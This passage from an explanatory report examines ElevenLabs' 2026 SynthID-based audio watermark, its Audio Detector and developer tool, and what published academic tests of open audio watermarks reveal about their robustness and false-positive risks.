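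Recorded Future did find that the campaign attracted very little engagement. It placed the campaign in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution measure of how far influence operations spread. Category 2 covers campaigns that appear on several platforms without significant audience engagement. The investigators saw little sign of the automated boosting that the agency's earlier operation had used, and many 9gag users recognised the accounts as fake. Either could help explain the low engagement, even if the classifier contributed nothing.

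## The watermark added in 2026 and what studies of audio watermarks show

The AI Speech Classifier looks for traces that ElevenLabs' models leave by accident. In June 2026 the company began adding an inaudible watermark based on Google DeepMind's SynthID. A watermark should be easier to recognise than accidental traces, because the engineers know what pattern to look for and can design it to last.

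### How the mark works

The method relies on masking, a limit of human hearing in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in pitch and time. ElevenLabs says it places its patterns "at frequencies masked by existing sound", so a listener hears only the voice, while a detector designed to look for the pattern can find it.

The watermark is part of the sound, so it can survive when an app saves a clip again and drops the C2PA manifest. Fletcher wrote that it remains after someone trims a clip, speeds it up, converts it to another file type or strips its metadata. Compression is harder to survive than metadata loss because formats such as MP3 save space partly by discarding sounds that people cannot hear, and the watermark is one of those sounds. It has to be strong enough to survive compression but faint enough to go unnoticed. Designers often spread a watermark through the whole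 clip so that the detector can combine many weak signals, but a very short clip gives the detector fewer signals to combine.

A watermark could also make up for the main weakness of signed metadata, which is that it can be stripped from a file. In what C2PA calls a soft binding, software reads the watermark in a stripped file and uses it to look up the original manifest in a database. C2PA keeps a list of soft-binding methods, and in June 2026 Fletcher wrote only of "the possibility" of adding SynthID to it. ElevenLabs' later documentation on watermarking does not mention soft bindings, so there is no sign that this has happened.

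On 17 November 2026, ElevenLabs released a test version of a developer tool that checks a file for the company's watermark. If the tool can identify the clip, it returns the product and model that made it, the time and a unique ID, but never the prompt or the account, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026). ElevenLabs can therefore trace a marked clip to some record of how it was made. The release notes don't mention the tool returning a manifest.

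Emerging Europe's *Europe’s AI labelling rules arrive* explains that the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content relies on both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. If the metadata is stripped from a file, the watermark has to work alone unless a soft binding connects it to the metadata.

### Which audio carries the mark

ElevenLabs first applied the watermark to text to speech for free users. Sood (2026) reported the launch on 26 June in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the watermark also covered "select paid features", and the company would extend it throughout July 2026 to all subscription tiers and all audio products, including music, sound effects and dubbing.

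It is unclear whether ElevenLabs finished that expansion. The help page describes it as a future plan, and the company says in its November documentation only that watermarking is for audio that comes directly from its own models. That could mean every product and tier, but the documentation does not list them. It is safe to conclude that free users' speech carries the mark and that paid speech, music, sound effects and dubbing may carry it too. If the watermark is limited mainly to free accounts, someone planning a voice deepfake could avoid it by buying a subscription.

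Customers could help settle this by generating a clip with each product and checking it. ElevenLabs suggests using its Audio Detector, but that tool also uses the old classifier, which can return a positive result for a clip with no watermark. The developer tool released in November would give a clearer answer because it checks only for the watermark.

Even if the expansion is completed, some clips made through ElevenLabs accounts could lack an ElevenLabs watermark. The platform also offers other companies' models, and ElevenLabs says their output is generally not watermarked unless explicitly stated otherwise.

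It is also unclear which watermarking technology ElevenLabs was using by November. The company named SynthID and Google in the first version of its help pages, but later reworded them to mention only "watermarking" and gave no reason for the change. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) still listed ElevenLabs as a SynthID partner on 24 July, alongside Apple, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. ElevenLabs also named SynthID in its 2026 election post. The company may simply have changed its wording.

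### Conflicting statements about older clips

The reworded help page also says that no ElevenLabs audio from before June 2026 has a watermark. This seems to conflict with Otaku Mantra's report on the Japanese announcement of October 2025. The report described the AI Speech Classifier as a tool that "embeds inaudible digital watermarks into every audio clip" from ElevenLabs.

The report is weak evidence of an earlier watermark because its account of what the classifier does is confused. The two company statements contradict each other only if the Japanese press release behind the report made the claim, and Otaku Mantra does not quote the original wording. A mistake in the article would explain the conflict, but perhaps not fully, because Pineda's report on the later 81 Produce partnership also mentioned a watermark among the protections ElevenLabs described.

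In an earlier version of its help page, which named Google's technology, ElevenLabs said that no audio from before June 2026 carried "a SynthID watermark". That wording allowed for a different, older watermark, while the reworded sentence rules out any watermark. ElevenLabs may have broadened the claim by accident when it removed the name.

Fletcher's launch post supports the simpler view that there was no earlier watermark, since it presents the new one as an addition to the classifier and does not mention a previous one. Even if there was one, ElevenLabs has not offered the public a detector for it, so anyone checking a clip from 2025 cannot count on finding a watermark.

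### What the Audio Detector finds

ElevenLabs launched the free Audio Detector together with the watermark. A user signs in to an ElevenLabs account and uploads a file. The detector first looks for the watermark and, if it finds none, runs the AI Speech Classifier. It returns a positive result if either check succeeds.

Combining the checks helps the tool catch more ElevenLabs audio than either could alone, but it also carries over the classifier's false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 8 in every 1,000 clips from other sources, the Audio Detector will wrongly flag at least 8, however good the watermark is. A user therefore needs to know which check produced the match. According to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*, the tool reports whether a file contains the watermark "or has a positive identification" from the classifier. This wording does not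 make clear whether the user sees the two results separately.

A negative result proves much less because the clip could predate June 2026, come from a product without the mark or from another company's model, or be too damaged for the detector to read. The classifier is a poor backup for recent clips because ElevenLabs says it works only with older speech models.

The tool also detects only ElevenLabs' marks. ElevenLabs says the tool cannot recognise SynthID watermarks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI, even though ElevenLabs adopted the same technology. ElevenLabs also says, in *Will watermarks cause my content to be flagged, downranked, or demonetized*, that no other platform can currently detect its marks.

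Google's detector has the same gap. On 7 October 2026, Google announced a public website for checking whether content came from its AI or its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site covers Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon" (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). ElevenLabs is not on the list. The site also requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

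OpenAI's *Content Provenance Checks* describes a third tool, which detects only OpenAI's signals. Someone who doesn't know where a suspicious recording came from might have to try several of these websites. Even if none of them found a mark, the recording could still have come from a company that doesn't add one.

This falls well short of Fletcher's stated aim of letting people identify AI audio "without specialist tools". The Audio Detector is free and needs no expertise, but it is still a separate tool, and listeners have to know about it, sign in and upload a file. Social media platforms or phones would come closer to that aim if they checked audio automatically and showed a warning.

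The November developer tool makes that more feasible, because a platform could build the check into its own software. Google's terms, by contrast, ban bulk checking by software, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). But a platform using ElevenLabs' tool would have to send its users' files to ElevenLabs, which has named no platform that does so.

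### The company's performance claims

In the launch post, Fletcher wrote that SynthID had met all of the company's technical requirements:

- a high detection rate with few false positives
- resistance to cropping and other changes common online
- no audible loss of quality
- no added delay before the audio starts
- no way to copy the mark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate

The post gives no figures for these claims and does not describe the tests. The only percentages in the Audio Detector's documentation are for the classifier. ElevenLabs later softened one claim slightly, saying in *Does watermarking affect my audio quality or add latency to my generations?* that the mark adds no delay "in nearly all cases".

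The missing detection figures matter most because a watermark detector can find more marks by accepting more false alarms, so a high detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same setting. If a watermark carries a 16-bit message and the detector reads random bits from unmarked audio, requiring all 16 bits to match a known message would wrongly flag 1 unmarked clip in 65,536. A damaged clip might have a couple of wrong bits, so the designers could allow up to two errors. There are 137 ways to get at least 14 of the 16 bits right, which raises the false-positive rate to 137 in 65,536, or about 1 in 480.

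Google DeepMind has published such figures for images. *SynthID-Image* (2025) tests a version of the watermark meant for outside partners. Rijo reports that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.72% of marked images across the worst-case changes in the test, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. The result is impressive, but it comes from the company's own test and does not carry over to speech, because sending a voice through a phone line damages a watermark very differently from cropping a picture.

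Google is more cautious than ElevenLabs about the limits. According to Rijo, Google warns in the FAQ for its public detector that heavy compression and editing reduce accuracy, that no signal is completely robust, and that the system can, very rarely, flag unmarked content. The FAQ gives no accuracy rates for audio either.

### Laboratory tests of other watermarks

Researchers have tested several audio watermarks whose software is openly available. In the broadest of these tests, *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 schemes and reproduced nine: AudioSeal, Timbre, WavMark, SilentCipher, audiowmark, RobustDNN, Patchwork, Norm-space and FSVC. They applied 22 types of distortion, in 109 configurations, to watermarked speech and music from three datasets, producing more than 200,000 altered clips. The distortions included direct changes to the signal, playing and re-recording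 the sound, and processing by other AI models. They assumed that an attacker knew nothing about how the watermark worked and wanted to keep the audio sounding good.

None of the nine schemes survived every distortion. This standard is very demanding, since a watermark that passed 108 of the 109 configurations would still fail. But the result does show that "robust" can't mean robust to everything, and that a developer's own tests may leave out important conditions. Wen and colleagues found that the designers of these nine schemes had not claimed robustness to re-recording, even though someone can re-record audio with two phones.

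*Limitations of Watermarking AI-Generated Speech using AudioSeal* (Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues, 2025) examines one scheme more closely. The team used AudioSeal to make ten marked copies of each of 160 recordings from 16 speakers, with a different message in each copy. They compared these 1,600 clips with 1,600 unmarked clips from 160 other speakers. All the clips were real human speech, which the team used as a stand-in for AI speech of similar quality.

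The detector gives each clip a score from 0 to 1. On untouched clips, marked speech scored close to 1 and unmarked speech close to 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 separated them with 100% accuracy. Light noise did not reduce accuracy once the researchers adjusted the cut-off. Heavier noise reduced it to 93%, but also badly damaged the speech. One type of filter cut accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

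The researchers then tried changes that kept the speech quality high. One lowered the average score of marked clips to 0.47, so the usual cut-off would miss many of them. This alone did not defeat the watermark, because lowering the cut-off to about 0.15 again separated all marked clips from all unmarked ones. A more serious problem was that the researchers also found a way to give genuine human speech a high score. The scores of marked clips and human speech then overlapped, and no cut-off could reliably tell them apart.

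A false watermark on real speech could be as harmful as a missing one on fake speech. A politician could dismiss a genuine recording by pointing to a watermark someone had added, much as the fabricated video that DW investigated used a false classifier score to discredit a real Biden call. ElevenLabs' claim that nobody can copy its watermark onto other audio is therefore one of the most important on its list, and outsiders need evidence for it.

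Faziludeen and colleagues say that their results are specific to AudioSeal but also cast doubt on watermarking in general. The first claim is better supported. Some of their methods assumed access to AudioSeal's watermark generator, and ElevenLabs does not give the public direct access to its own. But one method needed no access to AudioSeal's software, so keeping the generator private would not prevent every attack.

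More recent work also does not test SynthID. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares a new scheme with AudioSeal and WavMark on 2,000 speech clips. It tests them against MP3 and AAC compression and against neural codecs, which use AI to rebuild a sound from a compact description. Neural codecs are particularly challenging for watermarks because they can make a voice sound right without reproducing every inaudible detail.

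All three schemes in that comparison carry 16-bit messages, which allow only 65,536 values. That is enough to identify a company, but not to give every clip from a large voice service its own number. Fletcher says each ElevenLabs file gets a unique pattern, and the November tool can return a unique ID, so the company's watermark may have to carry more information. Fitting more information into the same clip usually makes it harder to keep a watermark both inaudible and robust, which is another reason not to use AudioSeal's detection rates to estimate SynthID's.

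SynthID could perform better than all of these schemes or share some of their weaknesses, but there appears to be no equivalent public test of its audio watermark. For voice deepfakes, the most useful test would measure the false-positive rate and how often the watermark is detected after a phone call, transmission through a messaging app and re-recording. Fletcher lists compression, trimming and speed changes among the changes the watermark survives, but not phone calls or re-recording.
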